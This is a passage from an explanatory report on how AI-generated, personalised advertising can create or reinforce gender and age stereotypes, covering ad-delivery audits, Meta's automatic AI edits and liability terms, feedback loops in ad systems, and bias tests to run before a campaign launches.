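The tone ad for women moved delivery 8 points towards women compared with an ad that had the same picture and link but no text. Earlier audits had found that pictures matter far more than text, but this ad opened with the word "Women", which Meta's software almost certainly detected. Some of the shift might come from having any text, but not all of it, because the tone ads for men and women both had text and their audiences still differed by 10 points. The smaller shifts are less certain. The researchers report a change of nearly 5 points among young adults as not significant, but changes of about 4 points among women as significant.

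Tone and theme ads written for older people backfired, cutting the older share of the audience from 14% to 8%. The emphasis ad for the same group left it about the same. The tone ad reached more people in total than the picture alone, but only about 390 of them were 55 or older, compared with about 530 for the picture. The researchers suggest, though this remains a guess, that the platform had already rated the hike as of little interest to older people and that the extra cues narrowed delivery further.

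Personalisation can therefore reduce a skew as well as create one. The picture alone went mostly to men, and the ads for women brought the audience closer to an even split, so an advertiser who wanted more women to see a hiking article would have good reason to use them. The same effect could weaken the US rules against targeting housing, job and credit ads by gender, because an advertiser could steer delivery without using a forbidden targeting setting. The emphasis ad for women never mentioned women, yet their share of its audience was about 4 percentage points higher than for the picture alone.

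### From cheap variants to a demographic winner

Suppose the bread maker company's agency used to pay a copywriter for each version of an ad. It could afford two or three, so it had to decide which differences between customers justified a separate version. A model writes twelve versions in less time than it takes to brief the copywriter. Video versions are also becoming quicker to make. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes a Meta studio in which marketers turn one video into several by changing the sound, length, captions or ending.

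An agency that needs different versions of an ad can get them most easily by naming different groups, because "for women" and "for retired people" require no research. It would have to talk to customers to learn that some buyers have a child with an allergy, or that their last machine broke.

Next, the platform picks a winner. Suppose the agency runs ten equally good versions, each shown to 500 people and each with a true response rate of 20%. By chance alone, the best of the ten will typically score about 23%, and the best score rises further with more versions. If nine of the ten address a particular group, a personalised ad will win nine times out of ten. The agency can then truthfully tell its client that a personalised ad beat the average, and neither has any reason to doubt that personalisation was the cause.

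The platform's reports also make demographic explanations easier to give. El Fraihi and colleagues studied gender and age partly because Meta breaks results down by those categories, which they name as a limitation. Marketers can likewise show a client that women under 45 responded best to the bread maker ad, but not that parents of children with allergies did, even if the allergies were why they responded.

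Cost per action can also mislead because it counts people who would have bought anyway. Suppose the company spends $1,500 on each of two ads, and each reaches 10,000 people.

| | Ad for women | General ad |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 120 | 100 |
| Cost per sale | $12.50 | $15.00 |
| Sales that would have happened without the ad | 90 | 50 |
| Extra sales | 30 | 50 |
| Cost per extra sale | $50 | $30 |

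The ad for women looks cheaper because it reaches people who were already likely to buy, but the general ad creates more business. The first two rows appear automatically in the campaign report, but to fill in the last three, the company would have to withhold the ad from a random group of people and count their purchases.

The company also learns little from a successful personalised ad. In *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked*, Rijo (2026) reports the marketing agency's view that Meta's AI ads can improve results while the lessons stay with Meta. Brainlabs has a commercial interest in saying this, since it sells the judgement that automation replaces. But if the company can't tell whether the words, the picture or the choice of audience sold its bread makers, it can't correct a mistaken belief about who its customers are.

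This can happen without anyone wanting stereotypes. A defender of the platform could fairly argue that advertisers return only if their ads work, and that the system drops versions that fail. That argument is strongest for a company that measures the extra sales its ads produce. A company that relies on cost per action counts an ad as working if it finds likely buyers cheaply, and an ad built on a crude generalisation may do that quite well.

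### Edits that advertisers didn't request

An advertiser that wants to avoid demographic assumptions now has to check what the platform adds. Meta treats most audience settings as suggestions, and it may soon remove the option to exclude placements, such as search results or the breaks between short videos, according to *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta has notified some advertisers but has given no date.

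Meta's AI also changes the ads themselves. In *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*, Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing told Gray (2026) that Meta turns on many AI edits unless the advertiser opts out, and can later apply new ones to ads already running. She thought the push had more to do with Meta's own goals for AI adoption than with advertisers' needs.

*Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026) includes accounts from two companies. The bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its ads that nobody there had made, after an account update had switched on a generative feature. The agency Exverus said Meta's AI had translated copy and generated images from brands' own photos, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled the features. Exverus pulled live ads to remove the changes. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved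 discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the marketing adviser Bram Van der Hallen saw Meta's tools copy discounts from a shop's website into its ads, even though the shop had turned promotions off in the original ad. To stop this, the shop would have to know about a separate setting.

These complaints come from people annoyed enough to speak up, so they don't show how often unwanted edits occur. None involved a stereotype, but the same process could undo a company's efforts to avoid one. If the kitchenware company paid for photographs of a father and daughter baking, and a default feature generated new scenes from them, the company would need to check every version to know who appeared in it.

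Advertisers can list words that Meta's AI must not use in their copy, and can set the logo, font, colours, tone and visual style, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Advertisers*. An advertiser could ban "busy mum" this way, but banning words does little to prevent stereotypes because the model can still write about the school run.

### Who answers for a stereotyped ad

Suppose the published version of a bread maker ad shows a woman baking while her husband waits to be fed, and people object. The language model's developer can reply that it sells a general tool and didn't write the prompt. The ad platform can reply that the kitchenware company chose to advertise, and the agency can reply that the platform altered its work. The kitchenware company has its name on the ad but may never have seen that version. Of the four, only the platform could easily compare thousands of advertisers' ads and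 notice that nearly all the bakers are women, but it has the least reason to look.

Meta's new commercial terms, due on 30 October 2026, would make advertisers "solely responsible" for anything Meta's AI features created or changed, including features that Meta itself had switched on, according to the trade magazine Adweek. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) relays Adweek's account, but Rijo couldn't open Meta's preview of the terms to check the quotations.

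The terms never took effect. Meta first moved the date to 20 November. On 28 October it promised not to change its policies without full consultation (Reuters, *Meta delays indefinitely its rollout of new commercial terms after publishers' concerns*, 2026). On 5 November it took down the preview and paused the changes without setting a new date (Tameez, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, 2026). The strongest objections came from publishers, who feared the terms would let Meta take content from their websites for its AI products. Meta called the move a pause, so the section on AI edits could return once it has dealt with the publishers' objections.

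For now, Meta's existing terms still apply, and they put much of the risk on advertisers. Adweek quoted earlier wording under which advertisers may "choose" to use Meta's AI tools and are responsible for how they use the results. Adweek didn't name the document, but the likely source is the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms, which a Meta notice quoted by Tameez lists among the documents whose current versions remain in force. An advertiser could argue that it never chose a feature that was on by default, though Meta could answer that leaving a setting on is a choice.

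Rijo adds that Meta's liability to an advertiser is capped at the greater of $100 or the fees the advertiser paid in the previous twelve months. If the kitchenware company spent $5,000 on ads last year, Meta would owe it at most $5,000, even if a bad edit cost it far more. Meta therefore has little financial reason to prevent mistakes on that scale. It also had little commercial reason, since its advertising revenue had grown 26% in a quarter, according to Rijo, more from higher prices than from more ads.

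### Complaints, advertising rules and sales

Marketers also have some incentives to avoid stereotypes. Since June 2019, Britain's advertising code has banned gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence. The Advertising Standards Authority, which enforces the code, made its first rulings under the ban that August, against ads for Volkswagen and Philadelphia cream cheese. The Volkswagen ad contrasted men in adventurous roles with a woman sitting beside a pram. The Philadelphia ad showed fathers too distracted to look after their babies.

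The authority can't fine an advertiser, but it can have the ad withdrawn and publish the reasons, which a well-known brand will want to avoid. The code makes the advertiser mainly responsible for an ad, so the kitchenware company couldn't excuse itself by blaming Meta's software.

The rule suits a single television commercial much better than hundreds of generated versions of an ad. Its guidance allows ads to show a woman doing the shopping or a man doing DIY, so a picture of a woman using a bread maker would almost certainly pass. If 95% of a company's generated ads showed a woman baking, each one might comply, even though the set would be far more one-sided than the company's customers.

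Personalisation also makes complaints less likely. When everybody sees the same commercial, people who resent the stereotype see it too. If women see the ad about the school run and men see the ad about precise temperature control, few people see the contrast between them, which is the most objectionable part.

Lost sales could be a stronger deterrent. Suppose 60 of every 100 bread maker buyers are women, and the platform shows everyone the same ad, aimed at women. If the ad raises sales to women by 5% but cuts sales to men by 10%, the company sells 63 machines to women and 36 to men, one fewer in total than before. A stereotyped ad can therefore appeal to most customers and still reduce total sales if it puts off enough of the others.

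Some industry evidence suggests that inclusive ads sell better. In 2024 the Unstereotype Alliance, which UN Women convenes and whose members include large advertisers such as Unilever and Diageo, published a study by researchers at Oxford University's Saïd Business School. They analysed 392 brands in 58 countries and found that brands with more inclusive advertising had about 3.5% higher sales in the short term and 16% higher in the long term.

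The alliance exists to reduce stereotypes in advertising, and its members supplied data for the study, so its sponsors wanted this result. That doesn't make it wrong, but brands that make inclusive ads may also have bigger budgets, better products or more capable marketing departments, any of which could raise sales. The study also covered advertising by established brands, and an AI-written ad for a new bread maker may not have the same effect.

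El Fraihi and colleagues had no commercial stake in their result, but they measured interactions with one hiking ad. Neither study shows whether a stereotyped ad or an inclusive ad for the same product would sell more if a company showed them to randomly chosen people. A large advertiser could test this on its own customers with a few weeks' budget. If the stereotyped ad sold less, the marketing department would have to justify its earlier campaigns, and the agency might have to justify its fees.

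## Whether feedback loops make demographic assumptions harder to correct

A company that never runs such a test still collects sales figures, but only from people who had a chance to see its ads. If most of them were women, the figures contain little information about men. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from. A loop can preserve a false assumption throughout a campaign or correct it, depending mostly on who keeps seeing the ad and what the system counts as success.

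### Twelve clicks against eight

Suppose men and women each have a 2% chance of clicking on the bread maker ad. The platform starts by showing it 500 times to each group. On average each group would click ten times, but women click 12 times and men 8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about four times in ten.

The system now estimates a click rate of 2.4% for women and 1.6% for men. If it always chooses the group with the higher estimate, the next 10,000 impressions all go to women. They produce about 200 clicks, and the estimate for women settles at 2.02%. This corrects the error for women, but 2.02% is still higher than 1.6%, so men get no more impressions and the error in their estimate is never corrected.

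Underestimates tend to persist because the system stops collecting the data that would expose them, whereas it acts on overestimates and collects data that tends to correct them. If men had produced ten clicks at the start, the system would have returned to them as soon as the women's average fell below 2%.

A simple remedy is to keep a tenth of impressions for men, whatever the estimates are. The table shows the average result.

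| Stage | Estimate for women | Estimate for men |
|---|---|---|
| After the first 1,000 impressions | 2.40% | 1.60% |
| 10,000 more, all to women | 2.02% | 1.60% |
| 10,000 more, a tenth to men | 2.02% | 1.87% |
| 100,000 more, a tenth to men | 2.00% | 1.98% |

Reserving 1,000 impressions for men loses no clicks here, because men click as often as women. If men's true click rate were 1.6%, those impressions would produce 16 clicks, compared with 20 if they were shown to women. The company would lose 2% of its clicks to find out how often men click.

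However, the reserve corrects the estimates but not the audience. With estimates of 2.00% for women and 1.98% for men, the system still sends 90% of impressions to women until chance puts men ahead. To avoid this, it would have to divide the impressions outside the reserve roughly in proportion to the estimates, which would give each group about half.

Real platforms are less crude than this. They predict a response for each person, and they learn about men from other ads. Rival bids also vary, so a man will sometimes see the bread maker ad because few other advertisers are bidding for him at that moment. These chance showings work like a small reserve, but they become rarer as the estimate for men falls.

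### Sensible learners that still get it wrong

A better algorithm doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, simulated a decision-maker that repeatedly chose someone from one of four groups to ask for help. All four groups helped 90% of the time. The decision-maker used Thompson sampling, a well-established method that chooses each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best.

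A simulated decision-maker began by assuming that each of four groups had a 50% chance of helping. One success raised its estimate for that group to 67%, and a second raised it to 75%, while the other three stayed at 50%. Over 40 rounds, the decision-maker mostly returned to one group and rated it above the others. Its estimates were more accurate when it chose groups at random. The same pattern appeared in two online experiments with 2,404 people, who had no reason to prefer any of the invented groups.

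This is a purer form of the bread maker loop, but its 90% success rate rewards staying with the first choice. By contrast, an advertiser that expected half of viewers to click and got 2% would be disappointed by every group and keep trying others. The mechanism should therefore be strongest where a first result looks good enough to stop searching, such as when an early ad beats its sales target.

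Language models can also develop biases as they make a series of decisions. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models assign tasks to invented groups that didn't differ. The models came to favour particular groups for particular tasks, and their assignments were less fair than those of human participants. Newer and larger models did worse. If a company lets an AI agent run its campaigns, removing old stereotypes from the model wouldn't prevent it from forming new ones from its own early results.

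### Loops in data, audiences and tastes

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision changes. It illustrates each type with a simulated platform that has 1,000 users in two groups. The platform recommends an item, such as a video, to anyone whose predicted chance of being interested is above 50%. In the three simulations described first, actual interest averages 0.7 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1.

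The bread maker example is a *model loop*, in which the system retrains only on responses from people it chose. In the simulation, the platform soon predicted the first group accurately but misjudged the second for much longer. Its predictions for the second group eventually became accurate because a few members scored above the threshold by chance and saw the item, which provided the data that a deliberate reserve would have supplied.

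A *sampling loop* changes whose data is available to learn from. In this simulation, users who got no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was already larger. The second group shrank from 504 users to 89 and stayed there. Something similar could happen to the kitchenware company if it looks for new customers who resemble its existing ones. A real difference in interest between men and women would then leave hardly any men on its customer list, and the company would base its next persona on that list.

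In an *individual loop*, exposure changes people's tastes. Users who saw the item became more interested and users who didn't lost interest, so an accurate forecast at the end would have shown a much larger difference between the two groups than at the start. Men who never see an ad for a bread maker may never think of baking, and data showing their lack of interest would then be correct.

These results depend on the rules of the simulation. The drift in tastes, for instance, follows from the assumption that anyone who isn't shown the item loses interest in it, which seems too strong for most products. The simulations show that each loop can work this way, but not how often it does.

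### People who pick up a model's bias

Marketers are also part of the loop, since they write the next brief after reading the last persona. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set was, on average, more happy or more sad. Half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on those answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

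Another 50 people then judged new sets, each time seeing the model's answer only after giving their own. They answered "sad" 49.9% of the time before interacting with the model and 61.4% of the time in their last block of trials with it. People who saw other people's answers instead of the model's showed no such change.

The model exaggerated because it relied on the best single guess, which can also make every bread maker persona a woman. The researchers trained it again on two sets of answers, each with a 3-point lean towards "sad". It reproduced the lean when the answers were otherwise correct, but answered "sad" every time when they were otherwise random. Clicks on a bread maker ad are also close to random with respect to sex, so a model that must name one best audience could always choose the same sex because of a tiny lean. This cause of exaggeration does not apply to a model that reports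 probabilities.

Glickman and Sharot also prompted the image model Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results were White men. People saw three of these pictures at a time for a second and a half. Before and after, they looked at six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% after. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

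The brief exposure had a real effect, a rise of about six points, but the researchers measured it straight after the pictures and didn't test how long it lasts. Participants also knew that the pictures were meant to show financial managers, so some may have taken them as a hint. In another of the experiments, people estimated the movement of dots. They thought that a biased algorithm had influenced them less than an accurate one, although the two had influenced them equally. This finding should worry a marketing team most, because a team that feels sure it is ignoring the persona may be mistaken.

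### Loops particular to generative models

Generative models add three more feedback routes. The first is tuning a model on past engagement. If an agency trains its copywriting model on its most-clicked ads, each new round of ads builds on the last round's winners, including those that won by luck.

The closest experiment concerns politics. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of identical language models. They trained one model in each pair on feedback from a simulated audience that was 90% Democratic and the other on feedback from one that was 90% Republican, using real survey results to simulate the feedback. On 160 new questions that divide the two parties, the paired models chose different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of model.

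In a further test on a small model, the gap grew from 21% of questions with feedback from ten simulated users to 33% with fifty, though the audiences' opinions stayed the same. Training both models on feedback from the whole population reduced the gap from 32% to 4%.

If an agency tuned one model on women's clicks and another on men's, the two sets of ads might drift apart in the same way. The comparison is loose, because the researchers deliberately chose divisive questions and lopsided audiences, and they didn't measure whether the models ended up further apart than real Democrats and Republicans. Clicks are also a much weaker signal than a stated preference. Pooling the clicks would be an easy precaution, but it would hide real differences along with false ones.

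The second route is through simulated customers that a company uses to select its ads. Suppose 45% of women and 42% of men care most about feeding a family, but a simulated panel puts the figures at 90% and 10%. The company then shows the school-run ad only to women and the temperature-control ad only to men. Both ads sell reasonably well, but the campaign produces no data on how men respond to the school-run ad, so it can't show that the panel is wrong. Here the error is present before anyone sees an ad, and if the company later trains its panel on the campaign's results, the panel will look accurate.

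The third route is slower and affects everyone. Generated ads, listings and reviews go online, and AI companies may collect them as training data for later models. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, imitated this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on its own writing. They started with 27,752 short biographies written by people, spread evenly over 28 occupations. The model then wrote new biographies, trained on them, and repeated the cycle five times. After each round, the researchers gave it real biographies and had it choose between the right occupation and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. Their gender gap score measures how much its performance differed between men and women.

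In one set-up, the model continued biographies from their opening words, so people had written about half of each text. In another, it wrote entire biographies after seeing three examples. The knowledge test has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Round | Gender gap, continued texts | Knowledge test | Gender gap, whole texts | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
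| Start | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

The gap in the second-to-last column rises and then falls, but the fall does not show a recovery, because by then the model scored no better than chance on general knowledge. Two other set-ups, in which the researchers used each round's model only to write the texts and trained a fresh copy on them, gave more informative results. The gaps there ended at 17.9 and 18.9, while the knowledge scores fell by only three to five points, so a developer watching only general ability could miss the change. The change mostly strengthened existing associations, so that the model became better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and male professors than female ones.

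The gap was higher than at the start in all 20 measurements, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall rise. Single rounds are much less reliable, since the score often moved three or four points in either direction. Another test, which counts how often a model prefers the more stereotypical of two sentences, showed a fall from 57.8% to 55.6% in the set-up with continued texts. Proskurina and colleagues also note that larger models, or companies that filter their data, may get different results. Earlier research they cite found that keeping enough human writing in the mix can prevent or reduce the general decline.

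### When new data correct the error

Platforms can reasonably reply that they collect many responses and that a false belief about men costs them sales. If the system keeps showing the ad to men and measures the right thing, it should correct the belief from the data without anyone deciding what a fair audience looks like.

The experiments partly support this. When Bai and colleagues gave their four groups different rates of helping, the same decision-maker found the best group and estimated most of the others accurately. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, both groups were equally interested, but the platform started out underestimating the second by 0.2 on the same scale. New clicks gradually replaced the faulty records, and the error disappeared. Glickman and Sharot found that working with an accurate algorithm made people more accurate. Most of the remedies Wu and colleagues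 tried for their models' invented biases had limited effect, but explicitly rewarding exploration reliably reduced the bias.

Exploration can still be too limited to detect real differences between groups. A company needs about 17,000 impressions in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% click rate from a 1.6% one. That is affordable for one ad and two groups, but testing ten versions on four groups takes nearly 700,000 impressions. Measuring differences in purchases takes far more, because purchases are much rarer than clicks. Since AI has made extra versions almost free, a company can have more combinations than its budget can test. An advertiser that pays for each sale may also see the impressions reserved for exploration as waste. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) argue in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that fairness can improve a system's overall performance when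 the platform plans for it over time, but their argument is theoretical, and the platform might get the gain while the advertiser pays for the impressions.

A system can also test new audiences without testing new ads. Suppose men click on a general ad for bread makers 2% of the time, but only 1% of the time on one that opens with the word "Women". If the second ad is performing best overall and the platform shows it to a group of men set aside for testing, it will measure the 1% rate precisely. The company may then conclude that men don't want bread makers. To find out whether they do, it has to vary the wording and the audience together.

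The measure of interest may itself be wrong. In Pagan and colleagues' *outcome loop*, a recommendation makes a click more likely whatever the user's interest, as a prominent position on the page might. The simulated platform's predictions started out accurate, but they gradually included the effect of its own recommendations as if it were interest, until they were about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. More data made this worse. Counting purchases by people who would have bought anyway causes a similar error. And if ads have changed people's tastes, exploration cannot recover what those tastes would have been.

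De Pasquale and colleagues point out that a single correction may not last either, because the feedback loop keeps running and can bring the disparity back. This favours remedies that operate throughout a campaign, such as a permanent reserve, over a one-off adjustment to a model.

### Evidence from live platforms

Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, searched for studies that tested remedies for feedback-loop bias over several rounds of retraining, in simulations or with live users. They found 24 among 347 papers, only one of them about advertising. Thirteen reported only performance, such as clicks, and four only fairness. Most had authors from industry, and the live tests mostly measured performance. Companies therefore do test these remedies on real users, but their published results seldom show whether any group benefited.

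The research gap is wider for ads. No published study appears to have followed an ad platform over many months to see whether its earlier decisions make a demographic skew grow, persist or fade. Most of the live ad experiments in earlier sections lasted between a few hours and six weeks, and each started from the platform's existing predictions. They can't show whether a prediction was right all along or the platform never collected the data that could disprove it. The evidence for feedback loops in advertising therefore comes from simulations, laboratory experiments with faces and dots, and small models trained under artificial conditions. That is enough to justify keeping a reserve, which costs little, but not to claim that loops explain the skews auditors have measured.

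Only a platform could settle this question. Because one model learns from everyone's responses, the platform would have to run two copies of its delivery system for a year, each serving its own randomly chosen set of users. Both copies would show every ad in the study to a small random sample of eligible people, but only one copy would learn from the sample's responses. Everything else, including the cost, would be the same.

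Each month the researchers would compare each copy's predicted gap between men and women with the true gap in its random sample. If both predictions moved towards the truth, ordinary response data would be correcting stereotypes well enough. If only the copy with access to the sample improved, the feedback loop would be the cause, and access to a random sample would be the remedy. If neither improved, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in what the system counts as success. Half of the ads should be general and half written for one group, so that the researchers don't mistake a poorly chosen message for a lack of interest.

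An outsider could run a weaker version by buying the same pair of ads every month for a year. The auditor could follow Corpus and Koenecke in measuring men's share of the impressions shown to men and women, and in treating delivery as equal if the 99% confidence interval includes one half. With 10,000 impressions, that interval extends 1.3 percentage points either side of the estimate, so a skew that grew by five points over the year would be easy to see. The auditor would also need to track prices, because the same trend would appear if rivals paid more to reach women.

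## Which tests find stereotyping before a campaign or product is launched

The results of a running campaign can hide a mistaken assumption about customers, so it helps to look for one before the campaign starts. For the bread maker launch, the company can test, in rising order of cost, its prompts, its pictures, any model that chooses between ads, its simulated customers, and a few real ads that it buys. Only the real ads show who the platform would deliver them to.

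### Why a published bias score isn't enough

Public bias benchmarks may not be enough to replace a company's own tests. Many use templates, such as a sentence with a gap to fill or a multiple-choice question about two people. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) points out that filling a gap limits any difference between groups to one word, while multiple-choice questions put models in extreme situations and restrict their answers. A model can also learn to answer "not enough information", but a request for a picture of a person using a bread maker requires it to choose what that person looks like.

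Two comparisons suggest that a model's score on a standard bias benchmark may not predict how much it stereotypes in open-ended writing. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) turned the items of a well-known multiple-choice benchmark into story openings for models to continue, and the two formats gave inconsistent results. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models write more than 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and the researchers recorded what else the model made up. Recent models score close to the maximum on the standard benchmarks, yet all 23 produced associations that human raters judged harmful, and even the least biased models produced 20 to 30.

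The researchers counted an association if two traits appeared together in the stories at least twice as often as they would by chance. They didn't compare the stories with real life, where some of the associations, such as low income with little schooling, also exist, so the results don't show exaggeration in the strict sense. Giskard, which published the study, also sells AI testing. But the study does show that one model's result is a poor guide to another's. GPT-5.4 made about 60% of its characters women, while GPT-5 Mini made about 60% of them men.

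Healey, Byrum and colleagues at Adobe (2025) warn in *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias in Generated Free Response Text* that short fixed-choice benchmarks can lose validity when a company uses the model in a different context. People reviewing the results also found faulty templates in a benchmark. The company therefore needs to test the prompts it will actually use.

### Test 1: changing the customer in the prompt

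A counterfactual prompt test on the bread maker copy has five steps:

1. Take the real prompt for Sarah's ad, with its product facts and house style.
2. Make a copy in which only the customer's sex changes, so that Sarah becomes Simon.
3. Write four rewordings of each prompt that keep the meaning.
4. Run every version 50 times with the full campaign brief and 50 times without it. Two customers, five wordings and two levels of context make 1,000 ads.
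5. Ask somebody who can't see the prompts to record chosen features, such as whether the ad mentions a family.

Teams often test demographic swaps without also testing harmless rewordings, which makes the result hard to interpret. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested whether a model's medical diagnoses depended on the patient's sex, and found that paraphrasing the case changed the answer about as often as swapping the sex did. The paper also repeated an earlier study of race, gender and pain treatment, and found that four of the five significant demographic effects had a matching effect from a harmless edit.

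Invented results for the bread maker show how to use the comparison.

| Prompt, with the full brief | Ads that mention a family |
|---|---|
| Sarah, original wording | 90% |
| Sarah, same wording run again | 88% |
| Sarah, reworded | 78% |
| Simon, original wording | 36% |

The figure moves by 2 points when the same prompt is run again, by 12 when the prompt is reworded, and by 54 when the customer is changed. If the figure for Simon had been 80%, the gap would have been too small for the team to attribute to his sex. The team also needs a benchmark to decide whether 54 points is an exaggeration. In the invented survey of buyers, 45% of women and 42% of men cared about feeding a family, a 3-point gap that is far smaller than the gap between the ads.

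A name like "Simon" may suggest an age or a social class as well as a sex, so it is a separate clue. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of models that rank emergency patients by urgency, researchers changed the sex and kept the name, then changed the name and kept the sex. They also measured the variation between identical runs, because even a model set to its least random mode can give different answers to the same prompt.

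The test works on simulated customers too, but the choice of measure matters. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one fact in each simulated respondent's profile and compared the shift in answers with the gap between real groups in a sample of 263 people. The paper warns against the common practice of dividing the average shift by how much the shifts vary. If changing Sarah to Simon lowered nearly every rating by exactly 0.1 points, that calculation would give an enormous effect, even though 0.1 is too small to notice when real ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2.

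Generating equal numbers of ads with and without the campaign brief shows whether context widens the gap, as Islam concluded it does for climate messages.

This is the cheapest of the five tests and the best at finding stereotypes that appear when a prompt names the customer. It can't detect a feature that nobody thought to record, or show what kind of customer the model defaults to when the prompt doesn't name one.

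### Test 2: counting who appears and what they do

The team should choose its benchmark before it generates any pictures, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the one that makes the result look best. In this example, it chooses its actual buyers, 60% of whom are women. It then runs its real image prompt 200 times without specifying a sex. Two reviewers who don't know which model made the pictures independently record the apparent sex, age and activity of each person shown.

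Suppose 172 of the 200 pictures show a woman. That is 86%, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the 26-point gap from the benchmark is too large to be sampling error alone. According to the activity labels, 75% of the women have their hands in dough, compared with 25% of the men. But the men's figure has a margin of error of 16 points because there are only 28 of them. The more strongly a model stereotypes, the fewer pictures there are for studying the group it leaves out. The team can request another 100 pictures of men and use them only to compare activities.

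Software can label faces faster than people can, but Aghazadeh and Kovashka, who used it, note that it makes mistakes and sorts people into a small, fixed set of racial categories. A team should also count each type of scene separately, because overall figures can hide differences between them. In Aghazadeh and Kovashka's counts of real ads, Black people were 13% of the people across all the ads, but 6% of those in clothing ads and none of those in shopping ads.

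Counting shows when a set of pictures is one-sided, even if each picture looks harmless on its own. The result depends on the benchmark, and it holds only if the company publishes the same mixture it counted. If the marketing manager picks her three favourites out of 200 pictures, the team has to count those three too.

### Test 3: swapping the person in the picture

If a model helps choose the final ad, it may undo the work of the previous test. To check this, the team prepares 40 pairs of ads. The two ads in each pair differ only in whether they show a man or a woman, while the people and scenes vary from pair to pair. The team edits both pictures in each pair so that the model can't favour an unedited original. It then shows the model each pair in both orders and asks it to pick the more persuasive ad.

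An unbiased model shown 40 pairs of pictures, each pairing a man with a woman, would pick the woman in 14 to 26 of them about 96% of the time. If the model being tested picks the woman in 31, the team shouldn't let it choose between a man and a woman. Repeating one pair a hundred times can't replace testing 40 pairs, because it would show only how consistently the model judges those two pictures.

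A model's stated reasons can also help reveal stereotyping, though they may not be its real ones. In Aghazadeh and Kovashka's tests, InternVL's stated reason for choosing a White woman over a Black woman was that she looked "more elegant". GPT-4o's explanations for choosing women for skincare and jewellery ads assumed the customers were women, while its explanations for choosing men cited promoting diversity.

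When a scoring model rates each ad instead of choosing between two, a small average gap in ratings can be misleading. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), researchers asked models to rate places from 0 to 9.9 on qualities such as the intelligence of the people who live there. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had a bias score near zero because it rated almost every place about 5.0. Its intelligence ratings still tended to be lower where infant mortality was higher, and this held under nearly every rewording. An ad tool that publishes the highest-rated version uses only the order of the ratings, so a consistent difference of 0.1 could determine which version is published every time.

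A model can pass this test and still judge ads poorly, because the test checks only whether it treats men and women alike. Measuring whether its choices sell bread makers requires real customers.

### Test 4: checking a simulated panel against real people

The company now asks its simulated customers and a sample of real ones the same question. A sample of 140 men and 140 women is enough to detect a gap of 0.4 points between men's and women's average ratings. The company also needs a simple baseline, such as a lookup table of men's and women's typical answers built from half of the real sample. It can then compare how well the table and the simulated panel predict the answers of the other half. If the panel does no better, it adds no information about individual customers, though it may still help rank designs that no real person has rated.

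Chen and colleagues offer a useful test for false gaps between groups. They call a gap false if the real groups differ by 10 percentage points or less and the simulated groups differ by 25 or more. This happened in up to 41% of their comparisons on the international survey. In the bread maker test, for example, 78% of simulated women and 40% of simulated men might say they would buy the machine, compared with 52% and 45% of the real sample. The real gap of 7 points is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to exceed 20, so the simulated gap of 38 is false.

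#### Wrong people or wrong answers

Tigre and Souto turn this comparison into a rule for deciding whether a company should trust, correct or abandon a panel for each segment. The rule starts from their distinction between a panel with the wrong people and one that gives the wrong answers.

To look for the wrong people, the company compares the panel's profiles with its customer records. It weights the panel to match the customers, then calculates how many people the weighted panel is really worth:

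effective size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

If 900 of 1,000 simulated customers live in cities but only half of the real customers do, each city dweller gets a weight of 0.56 and each of the other 100 a weight of 5. The effective sample size is then 1,000² ÷ 2,778, or 360, because those 100 profiles make up half the total weight.

The first check for wrong answers, which costs very little, is to give several models the same profiles and see whether they rank the segments in the same order. Tigre and Souto argue that agreement between models makes it more likely that a pattern is real, but models can share a mistake, as the four models did when they made most chefs women.

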